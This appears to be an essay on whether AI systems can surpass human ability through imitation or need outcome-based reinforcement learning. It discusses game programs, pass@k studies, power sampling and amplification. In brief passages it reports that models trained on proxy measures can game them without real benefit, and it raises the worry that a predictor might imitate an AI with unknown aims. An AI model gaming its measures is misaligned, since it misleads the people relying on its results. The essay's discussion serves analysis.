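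Byrnes once gave a chess variant in which rooks and bishops can move at most four squares as an example of a problem that only reinforcement learning could solve. A reader pointed out that a chess program from before 2017 would probably still beat everyone if someone changed its rules and made those two pieces worth slightly less. Byrnes agreed that he had chosen a bad example.

The same approach did not work in Go, however. A chess position has about 35 legal moves and a Go position about 250, so a program can't search as far ahead. Programmers also found it much harder to write rules for judging a Go position, since counting pieces is a poor way to tell who is winning. Programs that combined search with hand-written knowledge never got near the best players. Programs succeeded when they used networks that had learned to judge positions, trained partly on the results of games. Science is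 more like Go, because nobody can list all the possible next steps in a research project or write a formula for how promising the project is.

A third program learned chess entirely by copying another program's judgments, with no search or rewards of its own. In 2024, Anian Ruoss and colleagues at DeepMind took positions from 10 million human chess games and had Stockfish estimate the chance of winning after each possible move. They trained a network with 270 million weights to predict these estimates. Playing without search, it reached a rating of 2895 in fast games against people on Lichess, which is grandmaster level. But Stockfish produced its estimates by searching, and its own evaluations come partly from programs that learned by playing. The network also remained weaker than Stockfish. Copying can therefore transfer exceptional skill easily once something else has produced it.

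Every superhuman chess or Go program appears to have used game results at some stage of its development. A machine can play the simpler game of Nim perfectly without them. In Nim, players take turns removing objects from piles, and the mathematician Charles Bouton published a formula for perfect play in 1901. A machine that applies the formula will beat almost anyone who doesn't know it, without searching or learning. But the machine is only applying what a person discovered. The example shows that understanding can replace trial and error, but leaves open whether a system trained by imitation could produce that understanding.

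### Learning from experience instead of people

David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, who helped found modern reinforcement learning, think the lesson from games applies to AI in general. Their 2025 essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience* argues that imitating people can make a system competent at many things but is unlikely to make it superhuman across most important fields. Existing human data cannot contain new theorems, technologies or scientific discoveries. Silver and Sutton also think developers will soon have used most of the high-quality text that exists.

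"Welcome to the Era of Experience" uses physics to illustrate the limits of training on human reasoning. A system trained to reason like the experts of 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical event by spirits. One trained 1,000 years ago might have appealed to God, and one trained 300 years ago to Newton's mechanics. Each would have inherited the assumptions of its time. Progress required people to make predictions, run experiments and change their theories when the results contradicted them.

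Silver and Sutton also see a limit to process-based reward. An expert who judges a cake recipe by reading it won't give credit for a strange combination of ingredients that they wrongly expect to taste bad. If people instead eat the cake and say whether they liked it, the recipe can earn a high reward. Both rewards come from people, but only the second depends on the result of following the recipe. For other goals, Silver and Sutton suggest measurements such as a user's heart rate and sleep, exam results, or carbon dioxide levels.

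Their example from mathematics is DeepMind's AlphaProof, which began with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people. It then produced about 100 million more by trying to prove statements and having a computer check the attempts. People could not have written that many examples, and the checker ensured that the new ones were correct.

AlphaProof also got feedback unusually fast. A computer can check a proof in seconds, whereas learning whether a drug prevents a disease may take ten years. Toby Ord calculates that a single pass or fail provides at most one bit of information, however long it takes to arrive. A system that learned medicine only from final results would learn very slowly, so it would need earlier measurements that predict those results. Somebody has to choose these measurements, and the system can get very good at improving the measured values without making patients healthier.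 Silver and Sutton's argument is therefore most convincing in mathematics, programming and games, where results are quick and hard to dispute.

Han and colleagues go further and propose using rewards from the start of training. They note that most human text gives conclusions without the reasoning behind them. A worksheet may give 5 × 7 = 35 without showing that one can add 7 five times. A model trained to predict worksheets could memorise the answers or learn superficial patterns. Rewarding correct answers encourages a model to find steps that lead to them. Han and colleagues worry that a model that first learns to imitate text will explore only familiar kinds of reasoning.

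Han and colleagues compared programs that learned to play Go on a 9×9 board. One first imitated games by the top 100 players and then learned by reinforcement, as the original AlphaGo had. Another learned by reinforcement from the beginning. Han and colleagues conclude from the results that starting with human games can restrict what a program later discovers.

It is unclear how far this applies to language. When two programs play Go at random, one of them still wins, so there is always a result to learn from. A model that writes at random from a vocabulary of 40,000 tokens will produce a particular ten-token answer about once in $10^{46}$ attempts, so it would practically never earn a reward. Han and colleagues accept that training on natural language this way is infeasible. They suggest starting with artificial tasks that use very few tokens and gradually increasing the difficulty. Until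 someone shows that this approach works at scale, imitation remains the practical starting point, even for systems that later learn from results.

### The proof of the Unique Games Conjecture

In autumn 2026, AI systems produced mathematics that is hard to explain as a small step beyond their training data. On 6 October, OpenAI released 372 results, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which the computer scientist Subhash Khot proposed in 2002. The conjecture concerns puzzles with many unknowns, each with a fixed set of possible values. Each rule links two unknowns, so the value of one determines the value of the other. If all the rules can hold at once, the puzzle is easy to solve by trying each value for the first unknown and following the links. This method can fail badly if even 1% of the rules must be broken.

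The conjecture is that, with enough possible values, it is NP-hard to distinguish puzzles in which 99% of the rules can hold from those in which at most 1% can. This means that no efficient method exists unless one also exists for thousands of other hard problems. Aaronson (2026) explains in *The Mathocalypse* that, if the conjecture is true, many optimisation problems are NP-hard to approximate even slightly better than a standard method does.

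Aaronson's wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had worked toward a proof for as long as he had known her. Proofs in this area often rely on a code, a way of writing a value with so much repetition that checking a few places usually reveals a mistake. Moshkovitz told him that the AI proof "invents a completely new bizarre code" with a complicated recursive structure. She would have expected one of two other codes and called this one alien. She still thinks a proof with a more natural code may exist. She found the paper almost impossible to read without AI help. A computer has checked the proof using the programming language Lean, but when Aaronson wrote on 7 October, people had barely begun to understand it.

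Some of the other results went against what experts believed. In 2007, Aaronson and Greg Kuperberg asked whether a certain kind of outside help would let a quantum computer carry out any operation efficiently. The answer is yes, though most researchers had expected no, so a system that only gave the most popular expert opinion would have been wrong. A new method for multiplying $n \times n$ matrices uses a completely different approach from earlier methods and needs about $n^{9/4}$ steps instead of about $n^{2.37}$.

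People were also making progress on Unique Games. Three computer scientists hurried to publish a milestone of their own after hearing rumours of the AI proof (Quanta Magazine, *As AI Closed In on 'Unique Games' Proof*, 2026). The new proof therefore came from an active field with many ideas to use, and Moshkovitz noticed that it cites a lot of earlier work. But mathematicians normally draw on earlier work, and the new code is still the sort of invention sceptics thought language models could not make.

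*OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that most of the results came from giving one prompt to one agent. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result took about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, the company's most expensive service. A model's weights usually don't change while it answers a prompt. If they didn't change here, the model developed new ideas and reasoned about them at length using only what it had written. This supports the readers who thought that written reasoning could replace some changes to the weights.

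This result doesn't settle the question of the sealed box, because inventing a code to prove a known conjecture is a much smaller task than inventing linear algebra and then the sciences that depend on it. People had already stated the conjecture precisely, spent more than twenty years explaining why it mattered, and built much of the theory around it. The models in the box would have to find their own questions and create one new field after another.

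The proof also doesn't show that a model can reach this level without outcome-based training. OpenAI attributes the results to an internal model and has published summaries of its reasoning for ten of them, but has not described how it trained the model. More is known about related models. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of its public model, credits years of work on "pre-training, reinforcement learning, and alignment". In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims a breakthrough in LLM reasoning on complex math problems*, an OpenAI researcher attributes an earlier model's success at olympiad mathematics to general-purpose reinforcement learning and more computing time per problem. Correct answers and proofs are the obvious things to reward in mathematics, so OpenAI very probably used such rewards to train the model that proved the conjecture.

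If so, the proof fits Byrnes's prediction that language models could go far beyond human data only by drawing on consequences. But it is hard to reconcile with his February 2026 claim that language models owed their abilities almost entirely to imitation, with later training adding little. A reader replied that developers were already putting a growing share of their effort into reinforcement learning. If Byrnes was right about where the abilities come from, and this still holds for newer models, imitation accounts for most of what produced the proof, and his limit on what imitation can achieve is much too low. But if the limit is real, reinforcement learning must have added something essential.

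## What has outcome-based training added to language models so far?

Researchers can measure what outcome-based training adds by testing the same model before and after it. With one attempt per problem, the trained model nearly always scores higher. But it may simply have become more reliable at something the base model could already do occasionally. To find out, researchers give both models many attempts and calculate pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts is correct. If a single attempt succeeds with probability $p$,

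$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k.$$

For example, a base model that solves a problem once in 100 tries has a pass@1 of 1% but a pass@256 of about 92%. A trained model that always solves this problem is far more reliable, but the solution was already within the base model's reach. If the base model fails every one of several thousand attempts, the trained model has probably gained reach as well.

Two models with the same pass@1 can solve very different numbers of problems when given more attempts. A model with a 50% chance of solving each problem on any attempt scores 50% with one attempt and almost 100% with 256. If a model instead always solves half the problems and never solves the others, its score stays at 50%.

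### More reliable, with no more reach

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared open base models with versions trained using rewards for correct answers. For mathematics, they used Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion weights and a Llama model with 8 billion, and allowed up to 1,024 attempts per problem. The trained models solved more problems when allowed one attempt at each, but the base models solved more when allowed tens or hundreds of attempts. On a set of university-level problems, the 32-billion-weight base model solved about 9% more of the set than its trained version when both had 128 attempts per problem. Tests of programming and of mathematics with diagrams gave similar results.

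The researchers also trained their own 7-billion-weight model on 2,000 olympiad-style problems and tested it at intervals on those problems and on 821 new ones.

| Training steps | Practised problems, pass@1 | Practised problems, pass@256 | New problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
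| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

On new problems, the model's first-attempt score almost tripled while its pass@256 fell by about five points. After the first 150 steps, it improved mainly on its training problems. But when Yue and colleagues compared six training algorithms, three of the resulting models scored slightly above the base model on the new problems with 256 attempts, and all six did on an easier set, MATH500. None of the six ended more than about two points from the base model on either set. It is therefore safer to conclude that the training hardly changed how many problems the model could solve in 256 attempts than that it reduced that number.

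The two models also solved largely the same problems. On the 2024 AIME, a contest for strong American school students, the 7-billion-weight base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. The trained model solved 19, all among those 23. In a sample of programming problems, the base model solved 19 of the 20 that the trained model solved.

Some of these successes could be lucky guesses. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the right one about 23% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind the rarest successes. For five of the six hardest AIME problems they could judge, the base model had produced at least one sound solution. Guessing probably doesn't explain the programming results either, since a random program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests.

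The usual training method helps explain why reach changes so little. In group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, the model writes a group of answers to each problem, and training compares each answer's reward $r_i$ with the group's average $\bar r$:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma_r + \epsilon}.$$

Here $\sigma_r$ measures how much the rewards vary within the group, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Training makes answers with a positive $A_i$ more likely and answers with a negative $A_i$ less likely. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) points out that if every answer in the group fails, every $A_i$ is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. If a model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, a group of eight answers contains a correct one only about 0.8% of the time.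 The model therefore learns mostly from problems it can already solve fairly often. As it concentrates on the methods that work for those problems, it may stop trying the unusual approaches that occasionally solved harder ones.

Imitation did extend the range of problems a small model could solve. Yue and colleagues tested a 7-billion-parameter model that had learned to copy the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model trained with rewards. It clearly beat its base model at every number of attempts tested. The small model had learned something new from its teacher, but we can't tell from this comparison whether the teacher had learned it from rewards or from its own, much larger pretraining.

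### Sharpening without rewards

If outcome-based training mainly makes a model's good answers more likely, a cleverer way of sampling from the base model might achieve the same thing. Lowering the temperature, which improved the chess models trained on weak players, is the simplest way. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, proposed a stronger method called power sampling. It draws a whole answer $x$ with probability

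$$p_\alpha(x) = \frac{p(x)^\alpha}{\sum_{x'} p(x')^\alpha},$$

where $p(x)$ is the probability that the base model gives to the complete answer and $\alpha$ is greater than 1. They set $\alpha$ to 4. An answer that was twice as likely as another then becomes 16 times as likely.

Lowering the temperature to $1/\alpha$ applies the same power to each token separately, regardless of what is likely to follow. Suppose a solution can begin in two ways. The first has a 40% probability and leads to a single complete answer, while the second has a 60% probability and leads to three answers, each with an overall probability of 20%. At a temperature of one quarter, the model chooses the second beginning about 84% of the time because it is the likelier first step. Power sampling chooses the first about 84% of the time because it leads to the likeliest complete answer. This helps with reasoning when the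 likelier first step leads to many weak continuations and a less likely one leads to a convincing solution.

The sum in the formula covers every possible answer, so nobody can calculate it. Karan and Du instead used a standard statistical method that repeatedly revises a draft. The model writes a block of text, picks a random position in the answer so far, and rewrites everything from there. The procedure then accepts or rejects the new version based on the probability the base model assigns it, without ever checking whether the answer is correct. After ten revisions, the model moves on to the next block.

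The comparison model was trained with GRPO on competition mathematics. The table gives first-attempt scores for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics (MATH500), short programming problems (HumanEval) and graduate-level multiple-choice science questions (GPQA).

| Method | MATH500 | HumanEval | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 49.6% | 32.9% | 27.8% |
| Low temperature | 69.0% | 51.2% | 35.3% |
| Power sampling | 74.8% | 57.3% | 38.9% |
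| GRPO | 78.5% | 53.7% | 39.9% |

On MATH500, lowering the temperature gave about two-thirds of the improvement that GRPO did, and power sampling gave 87%. Power sampling did better than GRPO at programming, which the GRPO model had not been trained on. With several attempts per problem, power sampling also solved about as many problems as the base model, while the GRPO model solved fewer.

Power sampling won by much more on a third model, Phi-3.5-mini, scoring 73.2% on HumanEval against 13.4% for GRPO. But this gap is weak evidence about what rewards can add, because GRPO training had lowered the model's score from 21.3%.

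Power sampling needed nearly nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling. Ji, Tutunov and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Power Sampling*, made it more than ten times faster by choosing one token at a time. They proved that the chance of choosing the next token $x_t$ under power sampling is proportional to

$$p(x_t \mid \text{text so far})^\alpha \times \zeta(x_t).$$

The first factor is the one that low-temperature sampling uses. The second, $\zeta(x_t)$, is the sum of the probabilities of all possible continuations after $x_t$, each raised to the power $\alpha$. It is large when one continuation has most of the probability and small when the probability is spread over many. Ji and colleagues estimate it by generating a few continuations from each promising token. Their method matched or beat GRPO in several tests.

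*A Critical Look at Power Sampling When Test-Time Sharpening LLMs* (Talwar, Nemeth and Moss, October 2026) showed that these methods don't sample from the distribution they are supposed to. Karan and Du's procedure tends to move toward a highly probable answer and get stuck there. In Ji and colleagues' method, the most probable continuation dominates the estimate of $\zeta$. A third method, Power-SMC, develops many drafts at once, but most of its final drafts descend from a few early ones.

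Talwar and colleagues then tried a simpler method. A model wrote 16 drafts in parallel, and after every 64 tokens they kept the four most probable and copied them. On MATH500, the Qwen2.5-7B base model scored 39.0% with ordinary sampling, 63.1% at a low temperature, 70.6% with Power-SMC and 70.0% with the simpler method. The simpler method did worse than Power-SMC on GPQA, although choosing the most probable of several finished answers did slightly better. Talwar and colleagues did not measure the accuracy of Karan and Du's own procedure, so its results may have a somewhat different explanation.

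They also trained models to match the power distribution more closely, using the base model's own probabilities as the reward. This is reinforcement learning, but it isn't outcome-based, because nothing checks the answers. This training gave the best scores of any method on one Qwen model already trained to follow instructions. On the base model, it produced answers that were far too short, because every extra token lowers the probability of the whole answer.

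The critique changes the explanation for the improvement but not its relevance to outcome-based training, because the method improves reasoning without using outcomes whether it samples from the power distribution or just keeps likely drafts. Talwar and colleagues also cite experiments in which math scores improved when rewards were only weakly related to correctness, or even negatively related to it. In other experiments, training on a single problem gave most of the improvement that usually comes from training on thousands. A reward with so little information is more likely to bring out existing skills than to teach new ones.

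As with the chess models, sharpening works only when a model's likely answers tend to be correct. Competition mathematics suits it well because the training text contains many good solutions to similar problems.

### Learning to combine skills

Experiments with invented tasks give better evidence of new abilities, because researchers can control what a model has practised. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (2025), Yuan, Chen and colleagues first taught a model simple operations on strings of letters, such as $f$ and $g$, without any examples of $f(g(x))$, which means applying $g$ and then $f$ to the result. Training with rewards then taught the model to combine operations, including in combinations it had not practised. The researchers compare this to how people acquire new skills by combining old ones.

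Other experiments suggest that this does not always work. In *OMEGA* (2025), models learned separate mathematical skills through rewards, often reaching more than 69% accuracy on each, but rarely solved problems that required two of them together. On problems that needed a new strategy, accuracy stayed near zero in most cases. In *Select and Improve* (2026), models were trained on chains of algebra problems in which each answer fed into the next. Models that had first imitated some two-part examples learned through rewards to solve chains of three to five parts. Without those examples, models did not improve with rewards, even though they could solve every part separately.

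He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, found that what models learn depends on which tasks are rewarded. They had models insert and delete items in lists, search trees and other data structures. Some models were trained on single operations, and others on sequences in which each operation changed what the next one had to work with. Training on single operations improved performance on those but helped little with sequences, while training on sequences improved both. A small test on requests that needed several software tools showed the same pattern.

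Transferring skill from single operations to sequences is harder than the reverse, partly because errors compound over a sequence. Sequences also lead the model into situations it rarely encounters when practicing single operations, and it may make more mistakes in them. The reverse is easier because a model that gets a whole sequence right must also get its first step right.

He and colleagues also compared rewards with imitation. They trained one model on worked solutions written by a computer program and another on rewards for correct final answers. The model trained on worked solutions did well on problems of the length it was trained on but much worse on longer ones, where the performance of the model trained with rewards declined less. However, the worked solutions all followed fixed templates, and imitation might have worked better with more varied demonstrations. Some of the improvement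 from rewards could also be greater reliability on problems the model could already sometimes solve, because the researchers measured the accuracy of final answers and not success over many attempts.

Cai and colleagues tried to increase the range of real mathematics problems that models can solve. They gave a model 256 attempts at each training problem to find the ones it could barely solve or narrowly failed to solve. A stronger model then wrote solutions to 20 of these, and the weaker model learned to imitate them before being trained with rewards. They repeated this process three times with each of five models. On average, pass@256 rose by 9.8 percentage points over the base models, while ordinary reward training lowered it by half a point.

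Across the five models, the number of test problems left unsolved after 256 attempts fell from 538 to 350. The new training led to solutions for 226 previously unsolved problems, but 38 that had been solved before no longer were. Some of the starting scores were surprisingly low. Before the new training, a version of Qwen3 trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's reasoning solved none of the 2024 AIME problems on its first attempt and only 17% within 256 attempts. Something in the test, such as a limit on answer length, may have lowered its score, and training could have raised the score by helping the model adapt to that limit.

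Individual results also vary widely around the averages. Ordinary reward training raised the pass@256 of another Qwen3 model on the 2025 AIME from 12% to 37%, slightly more than the new method did. The same training lowered a Llama model's pass@256 on MATH500 from 74% to 55%. Rewards can therefore sometimes widen the range of problems a model can solve, but the new method doesn't show what rewards can do alone, because the stronger model's solutions supplied the new ideas.

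### Three kinds of starting point

Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, argues that these studies disagree because their models started with different abilities. What rewards can do depends on whether the model ever produces a complete solution, and on whether it can carry out each step separately. This gives three cases, which Qu calls regimes:

| Regime | Complete solutions | Separate steps | What should help |
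|---|---|---|---|
| Amplification | The model sometimes produces them | It can do them | Rewards make the solutions more frequent |
| Composition-limited | It rarely or never produces them | It can do them | Rewards, if some attempts succeed; otherwise examples of combining steps |
| Acquisition-limited | It rarely or never produces them | It cannot do some of them | Teaching the missing steps first |

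Most of Yue and colleagues' comparisons fall into the first regime, and Yuan and colleagues studied the second. The regimes have no sharp boundaries, because whether a solution is too rare to learn from depends on how many attempts the model gets during training.

Qu tested the idea on three models with 1 to 1.7 billion weights. One operation moved the first digit of a five-digit string to the end, and the other added 3 to the first digit, keeping only the last digit of the sum. Applying them in turn to 41235 gives 12354 and then 42354. The models had to carry out two to four operations, using both kinds. Different versions of the models first learned by imitating different examples, and then all received the same training with rewards. The table gives their first-attempt success on 150 new problems before and after the reward training.

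| What the model imitated first | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving the digit only | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| Moving the digit, then 300 combined examples | 0.3% → 17% | 0.1% → 23% | 0.5% → 40% |
| Both operations separately | 0% → 0% | 0% → 48% | 0% → 0% |
| Both operations, then 100 combined examples | 6% → 45% | 55% → 98% | 5% → 31% |
| Both operations, then 300 combined examples | 75% → 99% | 96% → 99% | 19% → 87% |

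Models that had learned both operations separately could do each almost perfectly, but none solved a test problem combining them in 64 attempts. Outcome-based training did not improve the two Qwen models from that starting point. After learning from 100 combined examples, models occasionally succeeded, and outcome-based training built on those successes. With 300 combined examples, it also raised the share of problems Qwen2.5-1.5B solved within 64 attempts from 53% to 97%.

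Gemma looked less like an exception once Qu examined its training problems. Before it was trained with rewards, Gemma had solved six of the 2,000 problems at least once, with 64 attempts at each. After the training, it could solve almost half of the new problems on its first attempt. The few successes among those 128,000 earlier attempts seem to have been enough for it to start learning.

This blurs the distinction between strengthening an old ability and learning a new one. A language model gives every possible text some probability, so training never lets it produce something that was strictly impossible before. But for practical purposes, the model doesn't have a skill that appears only a few times in 100,000 attempts. A more useful question is how rare a success can be before training can no longer find it.

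Qu acknowledges that the experiment does not yet show that measuring the separate steps improves predictions. The results could be predicted well just from whether a model ever produced a complete solution. Some models learned to add 3 correctly within combined problems but failed almost every time when asked only to add 3, so a test of separate steps can miss a skill that the model has. Qu's reward also required every intermediate string to be correct, whereas ordinary outcome-based training checks only the final answer and so could reward a wrong method that happened to work.

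### From small experiments to frontier models

All these experiments trained their models briefly, and the models had at most 32 billion weights, most of them far fewer. The 450-step run by Yue and colleagues involved about 460,000 answers, each a single response with no chance to try something, see the result and revise. Yue and colleagues suggested that longer training, or repeated interaction with an environment, might teach new abilities. Qu cites a 2026 study by Bansal and colleagues in which rewards increased both reliability and reach when reward training began partway through pretraining, before the model had learned to imitate worked solutions.

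Leading developers publish little about how they divide their computing between pretraining and reinforcement learning, but the figures they have given are much larger than anything in these experiments. In July 2025, xAI said it had trained Grok 4 with reinforcement learning at the scale of pretraining. In December 2025, DeepSeek reported that the further training of DeepSeek-V3.2, which included methods other than outcome-based rewards, had used more than 10% as much computing as its pretraining. More training gives a model many more chances to find rare solutions and build on them, though it doesn't necessarily produce new abilities.

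Earlier outcome-based training may also account for some of what the base models can do in these comparisons. Alibaba wrote part of the pretraining text for Qwen2.5-Math using a previous mathematics model that had been trained with reinforcement learning. In one of the programming comparisons by Yue and colleagues, the starting model had already learned to imitate DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. When such a model solves a problem on its two-hundredth attempt, it may be using a method that another model learned from rewards. The comparison would then make outcome-based training look less important than it is.

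The tests also consist of problems that people have already solved. A base model's training text is full of similar solutions, so the model has a reasonable chance of finding the right approach. A proof that needs an entirely new idea may be so improbable that no practical number of attempts would produce it. A high pass@k is useful only if somebody can easily tell the right answers from the wrong ones, as a computer can with proofs.

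Even if rewards only strengthen what a model can already do, repeated training could make the model much more capable. Suppose a problem takes ten steps and a base model gets each one right 10% of the time. It would solve the problem about once in ten billion attempts, so training on that problem alone would never get started. If the model first practises shorter problems until it gets each step right 90% of the time, it will solve the ten-step problem about 35% of the time, and training can continue. He et al. found that skills don't transfer this smoothly from single steps to sequences, so the practice problems would probably have to grow longer gradually.

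This process might explain how a model could reach results like the proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, even if each stage of its training only made rare successes more common. It would also mean that comparing a model with its base version after one short round of training underestimates what rewards can add over many rounds. A more direct test would be to give the base version of a leading model thousands of attempts at research problems that the trained version has solved. Only the developers could run this test, because they rarely release the base versions of their best models.

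## Are there routes to superhuman quality that avoid outcome-based training?

Steven Byrnes claims in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* that only consequences can take a system far past its data, which implies that the other methods researchers have proposed would fail. A model might surpass the best human thinkers by predicting things that people can't, by copying the combined work of many helpers, by learning from an overseer's opinion of each step, or by explaining data without acting on it. Developers can also search through a model's outputs without changing the model. Some of these methods avoid outcome-based training in the strict sense, using no machine results anywhere, while others avoid it only in the loose sense.

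### Predicting text can be harder than writing it

Eliezer Yudkowsky (2023) argues in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* that a model trained on human writing could become more intelligent than the writers, because predicting a text can take more intelligence than producing it. He imagines a web page that lists the product of two prime numbers, followed by the primes. Someone who picks 89 and 97 can multiply them in a minute to get 8,633. A model reading the page has to factor 8,633 to predict the primes. If the primes have hundreds of digits, a computer can still multiply them instantly, but no published method could recover them from the product in a reasonable time.

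Ordinary text contains milder versions of the same problem. Scientists writing a paper only have to report what their experiment showed, whereas a model has to predict the results from the description of the method. A speechwriter may spend days on a paragraph that the model must predict with a fixed amount of computation per token. People make mistakes without trying, but predicting a particular person's next mistake requires knowing a good deal about how they think. Pretraining therefore keeps rewarding improvement after a model reaches human level. The neuroscience test in which models beat specialists at recognising real findings is a modest example.

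Some readers objected to Yudkowsky's statement that the training task is "harder than being an actual human". One pointed out that a task has no single level of difficulty, because people can do it more or less well. Predicting the internet almost perfectly is far beyond any human, but predicting it well enough to write like a typical person is not. Another replied that it is possible to outperform people at nearly every task, including chess and calculating digits of pi, and Yudkowsky confirmed that he meant this. So the argument shows that the task allows better-than-human performance, but not how far training will get.

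Zack Davis makes this point in *Alignment Implications of LLM Successes* (2023), a fictional debate. One character notes that some web pages may pair text with its scrambled form, so a mind that could reverse the scrambling would predict those pages better. The other agrees, but answers that in practice deep learning picks up facts like that someone who spills a drink should look for a sponge, and doesn't crack such codes. Part of the reason is that each small change to the weights has to improve the score, and a model halfway to a method of factoring large numbers predicts their factors no better than one that hasn't started.

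Byrnes makes a different objection in *Foom & Doom 2* (2025). He argues that Yudkowsky is thinking of prediction as people do it, where expecting something is separate from doing it. A diner who sees a waiter slip expects his tray to hit the floor, but she doesn't throw down her own plate. Pretraining doesn't separate the two. When the next letter of a text is "a", training makes the model more likely to write "a" in that context, so the model comes to write what it predicts a person would write. Byrnes acknowledges that further training and odd generalisation can still make language models behave unlike people.

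The objection also matters for capability, because better prediction makes a model's writing more like human writing, but not necessarily better. Yudkowsky's ideal predictor would predict exactly which errors a person was about to make, and would make them if asked to continue that person's essay. The understanding behind those predictions would be of little use to someone who wanted an essay without errors, but far more useful in fields where people need the prediction itself.

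### Models of proteins and the weather

Finding the shape into which a protein folds can take months or years of experiments. DeepMind trained AlphaFold 2 to predict these shapes, mainly using about 170,000 structures that laboratories had already measured. In a 2020 contest to predict unpublished structures, its typical error was about one ångström, roughly the width of an atom, compared with nearly three for the next best entrant. No biologist can work out the shape of a chain of several hundred amino acids just by looking at it with anything like that accuracy.

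DeepMind's weather model GraphCast learned from 39 years of records. It takes the state of the atmosphere now and six hours ago, predicts the state six hours from now, and repeats this to forecast up to ten days ahead. In a 2023 comparison, GraphCast was more accurate than the leading conventional forecast, from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, on about 90% of 1,380 measures.

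AlphaFold and GraphCast both pass the strict test, because neither got any reward for the consequences of its predictions. AlphaFold did learn from some of its own outputs. DeepMind had an earlier version predict about 350,000 more structures and trained on the ones that version was confident about, but did not use experiments to select them. GraphCast comes slightly closer to outcome-based training. In the last stage of training, DeepMind fed the model's forecasts back into it for up to twelve steps and scored the whole sequence, which adjusted each early forecast partly for its effect on later ones. These effects exist only inside the calculation, since a forecast made from old records can't change the weather.

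Both systems show that the human limit on imitation comes from the data, so a model that learns from measurements of nature isn't limited by human ability. However, both are narrow tools. AlphaFold can't decide which protein is worth studying or design a new kind of experiment, and people had to choose what to measure before it could learn. Training on text produced a model that can discuss almost any subject, but it is an open question whether training on many kinds of measurement would produce a general scientific thinker.

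### Asking a predictor for the work of a better mind

A language model that predicts what would probably come next might produce better work if the prompt makes better work a likely continuation. Evan Hubinger and colleagues examine this idea in *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023). For example, a user could give the model the first page of a paper that appears to come from an outstanding research group several years from now, and have it predict the rest. This method doesn't change the model's weights or check its results, so it passes the strict test if the underlying model does.

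Something similar works in games. In 2021, Lili Chen and colleagues trained a model called the Decision Transformer on records of play that paired each action with the score the player went on to earn. When they asked for a high score, the model played like the better players in its data. Asking for a score higher than any in the data sometimes produced even better play, but not reliably.

One weakness is that a good predictor may assign a low probability to the prompt being genuine. Suppose that one in 100,000 web pages announcing a cure for Alzheimer's disease is genuine, and that a respected journal's name and layout are 1,000 times more likely to appear on a genuine page than on a fake one. A page with that name and layout still has only about a one in 100 chance of being genuine, so the most accurate continuation is a convincing fake.

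Even a model that accepted the prompt would have to make the discovery to predict it correctly. If it couldn't, its best prediction would be text that looks like a discovery. Hubinger and colleagues add that an AI would probably have written any future paper of superhuman quality, so the model might imitate an AI with unknown aims. They think it safer to ask for work only somewhat beyond today's best, such as what many excellent researchers would write if they had plenty of time. That reduces the danger but gives up most of what superintelligence was supposed to provide.

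### Amplification

Paul Christiano, one of the developers of training on human preferences, proposed combining models of ordinary human ability into a more capable system. Suppose Ana, a careful analyst, can spend one hour on each question, and a model has learned to imitate her answers. A city asks her whether to replace an old bridge, a question that would take her ten hours alone. In a step called amplification, she uses her hour to split the question into ten parts, covering corrosion, traffic, the price of steel and so on, give each part to a copy of the model, and combine the answers.

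Developers then collect many questions that Ana and her helpers have answered and train a new model to give the combined answer directly, a step called distillation. The new model can do ten hours' worth of work by itself, so in the next round Ana gets ten copies of it and takes on questions that need 100 hours of work. If nothing were lost, the fifth round would produce a model able to do 100,000 hours' worth, or about fifty years of full-time work. The model would never have to learn from anything except examples.

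Errors could compound quickly, though. If each helper is right 95% of the time and Ana needs all ten answers to be right, the combined answer is right about 60% of the time after one round and 0.6% after two. Ana needs ways to catch errors, such as putting the same question to several helpers or checking whether two answers agree. The MAKER system used this kind of voting to complete more than a million moves of a puzzle, but the individual moves were easy and most of the errors were independent.

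In 2018, Christiano, Buck Shlegeris and Dario Amodei tested amplification on five computational tasks, such as finding the shortest path through a network. Their model learned from examples of how to divide a problem and from its own answers to the parts, and it never saw correct answers to the full problems. It did about as well as a model trained directly on correct answers, though it took somewhat longer to get there. The researchers already knew how to divide these problems, so the experiment showed that the training works when a good division exists.

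AlphaGo Zero improved through a similar cycle of searching and then learning to copy the moves the search chose, but the results of games also corrected its evaluations of positions. Nothing similar corrects Ana's judgement, so if she consistently overestimates how long steel lasts, every later model will too.

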